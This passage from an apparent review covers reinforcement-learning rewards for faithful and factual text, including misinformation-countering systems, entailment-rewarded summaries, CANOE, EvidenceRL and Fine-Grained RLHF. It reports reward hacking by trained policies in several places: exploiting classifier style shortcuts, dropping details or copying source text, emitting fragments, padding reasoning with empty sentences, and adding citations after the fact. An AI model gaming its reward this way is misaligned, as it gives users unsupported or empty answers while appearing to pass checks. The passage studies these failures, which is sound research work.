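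These tests used the reward's own classifiers, so the human comparisons matter more. Ten people saw pairs of replies without knowing their source and chose the one that countered the post better. Two people judged each pair, and He and colleagues discarded the pairs on which they disagreed:

| MisinfoCorrect compared with | Pairs kept (of 50) | MisinfoCorrect better | Equal | Other better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
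| Real replies | 46 | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| FC-GEN, an older reply generator | 44 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| DialoGPT | 41 | 37% | 37% | 27% |

DialoGPT was trained to imitate the same replies but received no reward, so the last row is the best test of the reinforcement learning. MisinfoCorrect won 15 of the pairs in that row and lost 11, a gap that chance could easily produce. Its clear win over real replies may have more to do with how poor many of those replies are.

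The judges did not rate fluency or truth separately. According to the scoping review, MisinfoCorrect showed that politeness makes corrections more credible and effective, but He and colleagues did not measure either effect.

### What an evidence classifier can learn

The annotators judged whether a reply contained evidence or supporting words, so a false reason could count as evidence. Suppose one reply correctly says that the vaccine can't alter DNA because its mRNA never enters the cell nucleus, and another falsely says that the mRNA never enters cells at all. Both contain evidence in the annotators' sense, so even a classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would reward both. The classifier also has no outside source to check the reasons against.

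An imperfect classifier may not detect reasons at all. Numbers, links, technical terms, length and a confident tone probably correlate with evidence in ordinary replies, so the classifier can be accurate by relying on them. A policy trained on the classifier's scores would then learn to add those features, whether or not they carry any information.

Writing style is an even easier shortcut in the training data for MisinfoCorrect. The 573 negative examples match the number of Twitter replies without evidence. If the 573 positives include all 181 Twitter replies with evidence, the other 392 came from students. A classifier that only recognized the students' style would then label 84% of the examples correctly, with an F1 of 0.81. The real classifier's F1 of 0.92 shows that it learned something more, but not how much of its score depends on style.

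A direct test would be to change the facts in a reply, keep its form, and check whether the score falls. Neither He and colleagues nor Yue and colleagues report such a test, but He and colleagues warn that evaluation by classifier can be faulty and call for more human evaluation.

### RARG: adding scientific articles

RARG supplies the generator with evidence from a collection of titles and abstracts of about 1.1 million articles on COVID-19. A keyword search picks 20 articles, a fine-tuned retriever ranks them by relevance, and the generator receives the top three or five.

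In a test with known answers, the right article was among the top five results 75% of the time, compared with 54.5% for keyword search alone. It ranked first 51% of the time. The test collection had only about 5,600 documents, so finding the right article among the full 1.1 million is probably harder.

The generator is the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It first imitates replies from the MisinfoCorrect data, and PPO then trains it on the reward

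r = refutation + factuality + politeness + α · ( s(x, y) + maxₑ s(e, y) )

The first three terms are scores from BERT classifiers trained on human labels. In the other terms, s is the retriever's relevance score, x is the post, y is the reply, e is a retrieved article, and α scales the relevance terms. Using the most relevant article avoids penalizing a reply that draws on only one passage, which is a problem in F2RL. Training also includes a KL penalty, whose coefficient starts at 0.2, as in F2RL.

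The "factuality" score appears to be MisinfoCorrect's evidence score under a new name. Yue and colleagues list factuality scores of 0.693 for DialoGPT and 0.623 for BART, another older model, and He and colleagues had published exactly those numbers as evidence scores. The formula does give the classifier the retrieved articles as input, so it could in principle compare the reply with them. The results on vaccine tweets give little sign that it does:

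| System | Refutation | "Factuality" | Politeness | Relevance to post | Relevance to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.727 | 0.950 | 0.984 | 0.761 | 0.674 |
| Llama 2 with articles | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.984 | 0.776 | 0.694 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.857 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.805 | 0.690 |
| MisinfoCorrect | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.927 | 0.788 | 0.686 |
| RARG, imitation only | 0.922 | 0.944 | 0.988 | 0.804 | 0.702 |
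| RARG | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.812 | 0.704 |

Giving Llama 2 the articles slightly lowered its factuality score, and on two other sets of posts it raised the score by only 0.001. Either the articles didn't make the replies more accurate, or the classifier didn't detect the improvement. PPO raised the refutation score by 0.043 and the factuality score by 0.023, and hardly changed the others. All five scores come from models also used in the reward, three from the classifiers and two from the retriever.

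On a broader set of COVID-19 posts, BART had the highest factuality score (0.969), and MisinfoCorrect (0.955) also beat RARG (0.940), even though Yue and colleagues found that the older systems were largely repeating their training replies. For example, when one post said that studies were linking air pollution to COVID-19 deaths, MisinfoCorrect replied that the vaccine is "not related to COVID-19", which is false and off the subject. The relevance scores did reflect this problem, with 0.636 for MisinfoCorrect and 0.805 for RARG.

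RARG's own reply to that post was no better. It said that air pollution had nothing to do with the death rate, although researchers had reported such a link, and ended "Please stop this misinformation." The replies from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both called the claim valid, which Yue and colleagues count as an error. The refutation reward rewards the policy for contradicting a post and never for agreeing with one, so the policy can produce misinformation when the post is true. A system like this needs a separate step that decides whether to reply. He and colleagues suggest such a filter for MisinfoCorrect.

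Yue and colleagues did no human evaluation, citing limited scope and budget. They also say they did not test subjects far from COVID-19 or evidence from unreliable sources. The paper reports no perplexity or other fluency score, so it doesn't show how PPO affected fluency. They criticize earlier systems for repetitive replies but don't measure how varied their own system's replies are.

### MisMitiFact: correcting the draft

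The F2RL paper criticizes trained factuality classifiers and uses triplets instead. *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (Xu, Zhang and Deng, 2025) similarly criticizes MisinfoCorrect for not addressing factual correctness. Its system, MisMitiFact, uses no reinforcement learning. A language model drafts a reply from the claim and evidence. Three small critic models comment on the draft's numbers, named entities (such as people and places) and topic, and the language model uses their comments to revise the draft.

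In one example, the draft said that 66% of homeless people in Australia were men. The evidence gave 57%, and 66% was the share of men among people sleeping rough. The critic marked 66% as wrong and gave 57% as the correct figure. A classifier that detects only the presence of evidence would have had no basis for scoring the corrected version higher.

The training data makes such comments possible. Xu and colleagues took explanations by professional fact-checkers, replaced a number or name in each with another from the same evidence, and paired each altered text with a comment giving the right answer. The true and false versions have the same tone and layout, so a critic can hardly tell them apart by style. The method needs no human labelling beyond the published fact-checks.

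Xu and colleagues compared the systems on 100 false claims from each of two sets, with either Vicuna or Llama 2 as the generator in every system. Each cell below gives the FActScore, then an overall score that averages it with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of numbers, entities, faithfulness and refutation. In Self-Refine, the generator criticizes its own draft.

| Claims and generator | MisMitiFact | MisinfoCorrect | MisinfoCorrect with evidence | Self-Refine |
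|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, Vicuna | 0.733 / 0.838 | 0.540 / 0.683 | 0.727 / 0.844 | 0.752 / 0.784 |
| Public health, Llama 2 | 0.705 / 0.810 | 0.495 / 0.605 | 0.679 / 0.813 | 0.744 / 0.827 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, Vicuna | 0.771 / 0.840 | 0.432 / 0.742 | 0.729 / 0.830 | 0.777 / 0.828 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, Llama 2 | 0.686 / 0.804 | 0.363 / 0.649 | 0.490 / 0.751 | 0.697 / 0.806 |

MisMitiFact easily outperforms the original MisinfoCorrect, mostly because it is given evidence. Giving MisinfoCorrect the same evidence raised its FActScore by 0.13 to 0.30 and made the overall scores nearly equal in three of the four settings. MisinfoCorrect with evidence got higher refutation ratings than MisMitiFact in all four settings. The comparison does not include RARG.

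The critics for numbers and entities contributed little. Removing both changed the overall score by at most 0.011, while removing the topic critic lowered it by up to 0.040. One reason may be that many corrections don't need figures. The vaccine set has about one number for every 14 reference replies.

The critics' clearest advantage is speed. They produced 0.925 comments per second, 5.6 times Self-Refine's rate of 0.165. Xu and colleagues didn't measure fluency or have human readers rate the replies.

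### Later uses of reinforcement learning

In *Speaking at the Right Level*, Song and colleagues started with a model fine-tuned on MisinfoCorrect's replies. They rewarded it for readability and a simulated reader's preference, and used none of MisinfoCorrect's classifiers as rewards. Two experts on misinformation reviewed 50 replies written for people with high health literacy. They liked the scientific sources and clear structure, but found that many replies opened with phrases like "Thank you for sharing", included too much information and sounded detached. A politeness classifier gave the replies for this group 0.98, so replies can score almost perfectly on politeness and still be formulaic and rather cold.

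*Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, shows the risk of leaving factual accuracy out of the reward. It uses GRPO to teach a model when to question a user and when to give its correction. The reward combines scores for how well the conversation suits the user, whether the user can follow the evidence and whether the advice is practical, then subtracts a penalty for each question, but it has no term for factual accuracy. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO raised the average of the three scores by 0.01 to 0.03 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The factual error rate rose in five combinations, stayed the same in three and fell in one.

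Most of these changes were small. In the worst case, the rate for Google's Gemma on public health claims rose from 9% to 14%, while an untrained Gemma that asked a fixed number of questions had a rate of 1%. The conversations were with simulated users, so they are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

Real readers supply the training signal in Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections to misleading posts. A note appears widely only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training note-writing models on these ratings, which it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe a working system that includes a version of Grok trained on what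 people had found helpful. They don't say which algorithm they used.

In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned "Helpful" status. Separate models also choose the posts, filter the drafts and delete notes that are doing badly, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training the writer. Raters can also miss errors, so a "Helpful" note may still be wrong. But for posts with images or video, one filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. If a note says a photo has been taken out of context, the cited page must contain the same photo.

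## Summaries and answers rewarded for staying with the supplied text

Many writing tasks come with a source text, such as an article to summarize or a patient's record to interpret. A faithfulness reward for these tasks only has to compare the output with that source. F2RL relied partly on similarity, but output that contradicts the source can still be similar to it. Most of the systems below instead test whether the source entails the output, and one tests whether an answer contains enough information to answer the question.

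### An entailment reward for news summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, to summarize BBC articles in one sentence. They used XSum, a dataset of about 200,000 articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as its summary. Maynez and colleagues found much unsupported material in these summaries.

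For an article x and a summary y, the reward is

r(x, y) = (1 − α) · log P(entailed | x, y) + α · log[ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

P is an entailment classifier's estimate of the probability that the article entails the whole summary. The second term is the KL penalty, where π₀ is the supervised summarizer and a larger α makes the penalty stronger. The reward doesn't use a reference summary, so training could also include articles without one.

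Roit and colleagues trained one model with α at 0.2 and another with α at 0.1. (The first also sampled more predictable words during training, so the penalty isn't the only difference.) For comparison, they used the same classifier to filter the supervised training data, which left 60% of the examples. Three people rated each summary of 100 articles, answering "no" to a question if the summary fell even slightly short:

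| Summaries | Entailed (classifier) | Supported (people) | Salient (people) | Concise (people) | Words also in article | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC opening sentences | – | 24% | 63% | 30% | – | – |
| Supervised model | 64% | 27% | 62% | 35% | 69% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered data | 75% | 31% | 61% | 34% | 69% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83% | 39% | 71% | 45% | 72% | 20.1 |
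| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 95% | 57% | 78% | 61% | 75% | 17.7 |

Reinforcement learning with the classifier doubled the share of summaries that people found fully supported when α was 0.1. Filtering with the classifier raised that share by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error.

The classifier accepted 95% of the best model's summaries, while human raters accepted 57%. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a name, a number or a job title. For instance, one summary called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, which was true but not mentioned in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so training with it as the reward couldn't remove them. It may have accepted them because it had already learned the facts, a weakness that RefChecker's checkers share.

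A reward learned from human preferences improved faithfulness less than the entailment reward did. On Reddit posts, the classifier accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries, 99.4% after training with the entailment reward, and 94.6% from an earlier system that another team had trained on human comparisons. The earlier system's summaries were about a third longer than the supervised model's.

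### Why entailment favours short or copied text

An article entails a summary only if the article supports every detail in the summary, so adding a detail can lower the probability of entailment but never raise it. Because the reward has no term for how informative the summary is, only the KL penalty keeps the model from dropping details.

The formula shows how strong this pressure is. If training reached its optimum, the policy would write each summary with a probability proportional to

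π₀(y|x) · P(entailed | x, y)^((1 − α)/α)

The exponent is 1 when α is 0.5, 4 when α is 0.2, and 9 when α is 0.1. Suppose the supervised model is equally likely to include a detail or leave it out, and the classifier gives the version without it a 99% chance of being entailed. The trained policy would then include the detail this often:

| Classifier's probability with the detail | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
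|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 41% | 30% |
| 50% | 34% | 6% | 0.2% |

A loose penalty almost eliminates doubtful details, which is the purpose of the reward, but it also removes many details that the classifier scores fairly high. The loose penalty also favors copying. If a copied phrase scores 99% and an equally accurate paraphrase scores 95%, the odds of the paraphrase fall by about 30% at α = 0.1.

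Roit and colleagues observed the pressure toward brevity in tests with α between 0.1 and 0.5. When they loosened the penalty, the article entailed more of the summaries, but the summaries were shorter and had less word overlap with the reference. The share of their words that also appeared in the article rose, probably because they contained fewer invented details. The team also examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training, nearly always from rejected to accepted. In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail, as when "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". In 13 it had used a vaguer description, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth".

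Long copied passages remained rare, and a measure of the typical length of copied runs rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. The supervised model rarely copied, so long copied passages would have incurred a large KL penalty.

That protection depends on the starting model. When Roit and colleagues trained a T5 with only 220 million parameters using the α = 0.2 settings, its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references. They suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which increases the penalty for writing them.

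One-sentence summaries padded with invented details improved when they became shorter, and raters found the shorter summaries more salient and more concise. Shortening a long answer could remove more useful content, and this reward would do nothing to preserve it.

### CANOE: short questions that train long answers

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes CANOE, a system that trains on questions with answers of a word or two, which a program can check by exact match. CANOE uses the same questions to train long answers without judging those answers directly.

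The training data starts from triplets in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-4o turns a triplet such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan) into a passage and a question, and the triplet's object is the correct answer. The 10,000 examples come in four kinds:

- **Direct (2,000):** the passage states the answer.
- **Multi-step (2,000):** the answer requires linking two to four facts.
- **Mixed (1,000):** the input combines passages on different subjects.
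- **Counterfactual (5,000):** a similar but wrong object replaces the true one, and the passage and the expected answer both follow the false version.

The counterfactual examples make memory useless. If the passage says that Super Mario comes from South Korea, the reward goes to "South Korea".

For each question, the policy writes its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer. The reward is

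R = R_accuracy + R_proxy + R_format

and each term is 0 or 1. R_accuracy is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the expected one, and R_format is 1 if the output has the required parts. For R_proxy, the system removes the original passage, puts the long answer in its place, and asks the model the question again. The term is 1 if the model now gives the right short answer. Training uses GRPO with seven outputs per question.

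The proxy term makes the long answer include the information the question needs, but checks nothing else. "Super Mario comes from Japan and first appeared in 1975" would earn full reward even if the passage gave no date. When the passage is true, the model might also answer correctly from memory after reading a useless long answer, and only the counterfactual half of the data rules this out. A long answer that copied the whole passage would also be rewarded. Si and colleagues tried adding a length reward to prevent this, but it made no significant difference.

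They compared CANOE with three other ways of training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples; Context-DPO, which uses pairs of faithful and unfaithful short answers; and SCOPE, which uses preference training on a single task, here XSum summaries. The first two columns of the table give the share of responses that contain the right answer. The next three give the share in which MiniCheck, a checker that wasn't part of the reward, found no unsupported statement. The average covers all 11 test sets.

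| Model | Altered passages (ConFiQA) | Retrieved passages | Summaries | Simplified text | Long answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.2 | 44.8 | 64.2 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 57.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.3 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 74.2 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 43.8 | 65.2 | 78.2 | 59.1 | 59.8 |
| SCOPE | 64.6 | 46.2 | 70.3 | 80.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 64.9 | 73.6 |
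| GPT-4o | 42.7 | 57.8 | 80.7 | 88.1 | 70.3 | 65.3 |

CANOE beat the other training methods in every column, including SCOPE on the summaries SCOPE was trained on. Its gains on long text are the most impressive because its training data contained no long reference answers. Its lead over GPT-4o is less meaningful because it comes mostly from tests with altered passages, where GPT-4o often gives the true answer instead of the one in the passage. GPT-4o did better on retrieved passages and on all three long-text tasks.

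The clearest evidence for the proxy reward comes from a run without the long answer. Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 with ordinary GRPO on the same questions, rewarding only the short answer. The model learned to reply to everything with a fragment of the source. Asked to summarize an article about a struggling comedy venue, it wrote "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o rated the quality of its long-form output at 23.5 out of 100, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 for CANOE. Si and colleagues don't report a faithfulness score for this model because the measure is meaningless for such fragments, which contain no statement that could be unsupported.

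Replacing the counterfactual data with the same number of true examples lowered average accuracy on the short tasks from 73.1 to 67.8 and average faithfulness on the long tasks from 74.6 to 69.7.

### EvidenceRL: rewarding reasoning that fits the record

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for being right and for giving reasons that fit the evidence. In their main task, a model reads an intensive-care patient's notes and lists five heart diagnoses, each with a paragraph of reasoning. They used 3,700 cases for training and 1,000 for testing, and took the correct diagnoses from the hospital's diagnosis codes. They also trained models on multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam.

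The reward is

r = r_format + r_correct + 2 · (r_ground + 1)/2

The first term is 1 if the output has the required structure. The second is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely match a correct one, judged by embedding similarity. The third measures grounding, or how well the evidence supports the reasoning, and has twice the weight of the others.

To compute it, the system splits the patient's notes into sections, such as the physical exam and the imaging reports, and adds the main complaint and medical history to each. An entailment model scores each section by the probability that it entails the reasoning minus the probability that it contradicts the reasoning. For each of the top three diagnoses, the system keeps the score furthest from zero, positive or negative, and then averages the three scores.

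This avoids the dilution that averaging causes in F2RL. A strong contradiction can also override weaker support, whereas RefChecker accepts a claim that any one passage supports. But the entailment model scores the reasoning, so a paragraph that only restates the notes should score well even if the diagnosis doesn't follow from them, and the correctness term has to guard against that.

Tamo and colleagues compared GRPO on this reward with two methods that leave the model unchanged: Self-RAG, which retrieves evidence when the model's confidence is low, and self-consistency, which combines ten samples. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on well-grounded correct answers and DPO on pairs ranked only by grounding. The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. F1 measures the accuracy of the top three diagnoses. Diagnoses with a grounding score above 0.5 count as supported, and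 those with a score below −0.5 count as contradicted.

| Method | F1 | Correct and supported | Correct but contradicted | Wrong and contradicted | Share of correct diagnoses supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.0 | 31.8% | 6.2% | 11.6% | 72.5% |
| Self-RAG | 36.5 | 26.0% | 10.4% | 17.3% | 59.6% |
| Self-consistency | 39.3 | 33.6% | 5.9% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.1 | 41.3% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 67.0% |
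| DPO on grounding | 38.7 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 82.2% |
| EvidenceRL | 54.5 | 61.6% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 87.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model more accurate but doubled the share of diagnoses that were correct but given for reasons the evidence contradicted. DPO on grounding improved the reasons but hardly changed accuracy. EvidenceRL improved both accuracy and the reasons.

This was the best case, and on Google's three Gemma models EvidenceRL raised F1 by only about 3 points. Its share of correct diagnoses with support was lower than DPO's on three of the five models trained with both methods. The largest gap was 10 points, on Gemma 4B (76.4% against 86.4%). EvidenceRL was, however, more accurate than DPO on all five.

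The grounding figures also come from the entailment model that supplied the reward, so Tamo and colleagues rescored the outputs with a second entailment model. The share of wrong and contradicted diagnoses still fell for all five models, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 to 13.4 under the original entailment model. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to the second entailment model's lack of medical training. But the policy may instead have partly learned to score well on the original entailment model in particular, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

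On the bar exam, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 raised the share of its correct answers that had supported reasoning from 32.8% to 67.6%. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, a gain well within the margin of error on such a small test.

### Rewarding each step, and withholding credit for unsupported answers

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and that text can depart from the source even when the answer doesn't. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions about news articles. A judge model found 67% of its answers faithful, but only 6% of its reasoning texts were free of unfaithful sentences. Their method, FaithRL, gives each reasoning sentence +1 or −1 for faithfulness when the final answer is right, and gives every sentence −1 when the answer is wrong. The policy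 exploited this reward by writing sentences that were true to the source but added nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore compare each sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, they deduct 0.2 for the first repeat of that earlier sentence, 0.4 for the second, and so on, until the fifth repeat earns nothing. Removing this penalty lowered average answer faithfulness across five test sets from 79.8% to 77.9%. Faithfulness fell more, to 67.2%, without the step that cuts the reasoning at an unfaithful sentence and samples a new continuation from that point. GRPO with a reward for correct answers alone made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less so.

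Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, found a similar split in a medical model that searches for its own evidence and cites it. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that had no citation, or whose citation didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. Replacing its search results with irrelevant text lowered its accuracy by only 5 points. Chen and colleagues then gave no credit for a correct answer unless the entailment score of every claim against its own citations exceeded 0.7. Their reward also includes the average entailment score, a term for relevant searches and a small penalty for each search, since a model could otherwise add citations until one happened to fit. With this reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. Irrelevant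 search results now lowered accuracy by 17 points, so the model was using its evidence. When the reward kept the entailment term but gave credit for every correct answer, 12.8% of claims were unsupported.

### Does faithfulness cost accuracy?

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that require combining facts from several documents, with irrelevant documents mixed in. In the fullest version of their system, CRAFT, the model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons from them and answers. GRPO trains the model with rewards for format, choice of documents, the exact answer and faithfulness. The faithfulness reward averages four yes-or-no verdicts from a judge model: whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the listed documents, whether those documents support its claims, and whether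 the answer follows from the reasoning.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without the faithfulness reward in each of four output formats, then evaluated each version on three test sets. Adding the reward raised accuracy by an average of 1.75 points and faithfulness by 1.89, and both improved in all 12 combinations of format and test set. The gains are small, and the 12 results apparently come from only four pairs of trained models. The same judge supplied both the training reward and the test scores, although it agreed with human annotators on 93% of verdicts in a sample of 500 outputs.

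EvidenceRL and MedAgent-R1 allow similar comparisons. Each row below compares a model trained without a faithfulness reward to one trained with it. The systems use different measures, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| System and model | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, Qwen 7B (hardest test set, fullest format) | 51.5 → 53.1 | 82.0 → 83.9 |
| MedAgent-R1, Qwen 7B | 74.8 → 75.1 | 71.5 → 95.3 |
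| EvidenceRL, Llama 3B | 57.5 → 54.5 | 56.4 → 77.0 |
| EvidenceRL, Gemma 4B | 49.7 → 46.8 | 39.4 → 54.0 |
| EvidenceRL, Gemma 12B | 54.2 → 49.3 | 25.8 → 38.0 |

A trade-off is therefore not inevitable, but EvidenceRL shows one, a loss of 3 to 5 points of F1. Tamo and colleagues call this loss minor, and the trained models were still more accurate than the untrained ones.

The weight on faithfulness probably doesn't explain the difference. EvidenceRL's reward gives 3 points to a fully correct answer with neutral grounding, the same as to a completely wrong answer with perfect grounding. MedAgent-R1 penalizes unsupported correct answers even more heavily, yet its accuracy didn't drop.

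Differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. In CRAFT's test sets, the documents contain the facts needed for the answer, so reading them carefully helps the model answer correctly. MedAgent-R1 can keep searching until it finds support. A hospital's diagnosis codes may include conditions that the notes barely mention, in which case EvidenceRL's grounding term discourages a diagnosis that the correctness term rewards.

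The task may also determine whether rewarding correct answers alone is enough. Training on this reward alone doubled the rate of unsupported claims in MedAgent-R1 but improved grounding on all three EvidenceRL models in the table. In CRAFT's simplest format with reasoning, the reward without the judge covers only format and the answer, and training on it raised faithfulness on two test sets and lowered it slightly on the third. A model can often answer medical exam questions from memory and earn the reward without using the evidence, but it can't remember the notes of a patient it has never seen.

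Model size also matters. Training with CRAFT's full format made a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model worse on all three test sets, with exact answers falling from 6.0% to 1.4% on the easiest. By the end of training, the model earned 97% of the format reward but only 7% of the answer reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter version improved on all three test sets.

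## Several reward models in one PPO run: Fine-Grained RLHF

Most of the systems so far add up their scores and give the policy one number for the whole text. In a long answer, that number doesn't show which sentence was at fault or what was wrong with it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate reward model for each kind of error and applies each score at the part of the text it rates. The method is called Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The models are small by current standards, but the experiments show clearly how rewards compete within one training run.

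### Three reward models for one answer

The task is to answer an ambiguous factual question in a few sentences, using supplied passages. The data has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model called T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, sampled one answer from it for each remaining question, and paid crowd workers to mark the errors. They then trained three reward models on these marks:

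| Reward model | What it penalizes | Unit it scores | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Facts that are wrong or unverifiable given the passages | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Missing information | Whole answer | Any number | 70.9% (on pairs) |

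The factuality model judges sentences against the supplied passages, so by the usual definition it measures faithfulness. The units are sentences and parts of sentences because workers agreed reasonably well on which of these contained an error, though they seldom marked exactly the same words.

Annotators took about six minutes per question to mark errors, the same as to compare four answers for overall quality, and about 15 minutes to write a good answer. The error labels were also easier to learn from than the overall comparisons. A reward model trained on the comparisons picked the better answer only 57.2% of the time.

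### Applying each score where it belongs

The reward for token t is

r_t = Σₖ wₖ · (score from model k if t ends one of its units, otherwise 0) − β · log( π(y_t) / π₀(y_t) )

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The weights w are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

In the paper's example, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer wrongly says that it takes longer, and the second correctly says that the boiling point is lower. The end of the first sentence receives +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The end of the second receives +0.3 for relevance, +0.5 for factuality and +0.3 for completeness. PPO computes each token's advantage from the rewards that come at or after it, and nearer rewards count more. The −0.5 therefore lowers the advantages of tokens in the first sentence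 but not those in the second.

In a separate experiment on toxic language, Fine-Grained RLHF reports better results from rewarding each sentence than from scoring the whole text at the end. Each sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity it caused. These drops add up to the whole-text score, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in where the reward arrives. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also preserved fluency better, with a perplexity of 9.77, compared with 11.75 for the single score and 9.58 for the model before RL training.

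Scoring each unit can reward longer outputs, an effect Wu and colleagues don't discuss. Any extra sentence with a better than even chance of passing the factuality model raises the expected reward. Before reinforcement learning, 75% of sentences passed, so an average sentence added 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25. Only 51% of the smaller units passed the relevance model, so padding of below-average relevance lowered the expected reward, which made the relevance score the main limit on length.

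### Results, and what changing the weights did

The table gives the reward models' own scores on the test questions. For relevance and factuality, these are the shares of units that passed.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 | – |
| PPO on overall preference | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 | – |
| Fine-Grained, relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
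| Fine-Grained, relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| Fine-Grained, relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

People who checked 200 answers also found fewer factual errors with the standard weights than with either of the first two methods. They judged these answers more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They rated them better overall in 30.5% and worse in 24.5%, a difference of 12 answers that could easily be due to chance.

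Changing one weight by 0.1 moved every score. A heavier relevance weight yields short, direct answers that omit more and contain more factual errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the relevance model penalizes background material from the passages.

Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. These scores come from the development questions:

| Reward models used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
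|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Removing the factuality model made it answer directly, without using the passages, and invent facts. Its factuality score fell below the 73.5% it had before reinforcement learning. In F2RL, by contrast, removing a term barely changed the other scores.

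The competition also showed up during training. Relevance rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Factuality rose throughout.

Keeping the reward models separate at least lets a developer see this trade-off and adjust it. *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined its aspects before training the reward model. A judge model compared two answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution, then gave one overall preference, and the reward model learned only from that preference. Changing the priorities would require new labels and a new reward model.

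### An earlier sum of rewards for dialogue

Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, had already combined several rewards to train a chatbot that plays a character. The character comes with four or five facts, such as "i 'm 40 years old". The reward is a weighted sum of four scores:

- **Consistency (weight 0.4):** the average probability that a fact entails the reply, minus twice the average probability that it contradicts the reply.
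- **Coherence (0.16):** the reply's similarity to the previous message.
- **Fluency (0.22):** how predictable the reply is to a language model.
- **Non-repetition (0.22):** the share of words that aren't repeats.

They trained the model with an actor-critic method related to PPO but without the clipping. Seven people judged 100 pairs of replies. The share of replies consistent with the character rose from 43.7% to 52.7%, contradictions fell from 17.7% to 14.0%, and average plausibility rose from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5.

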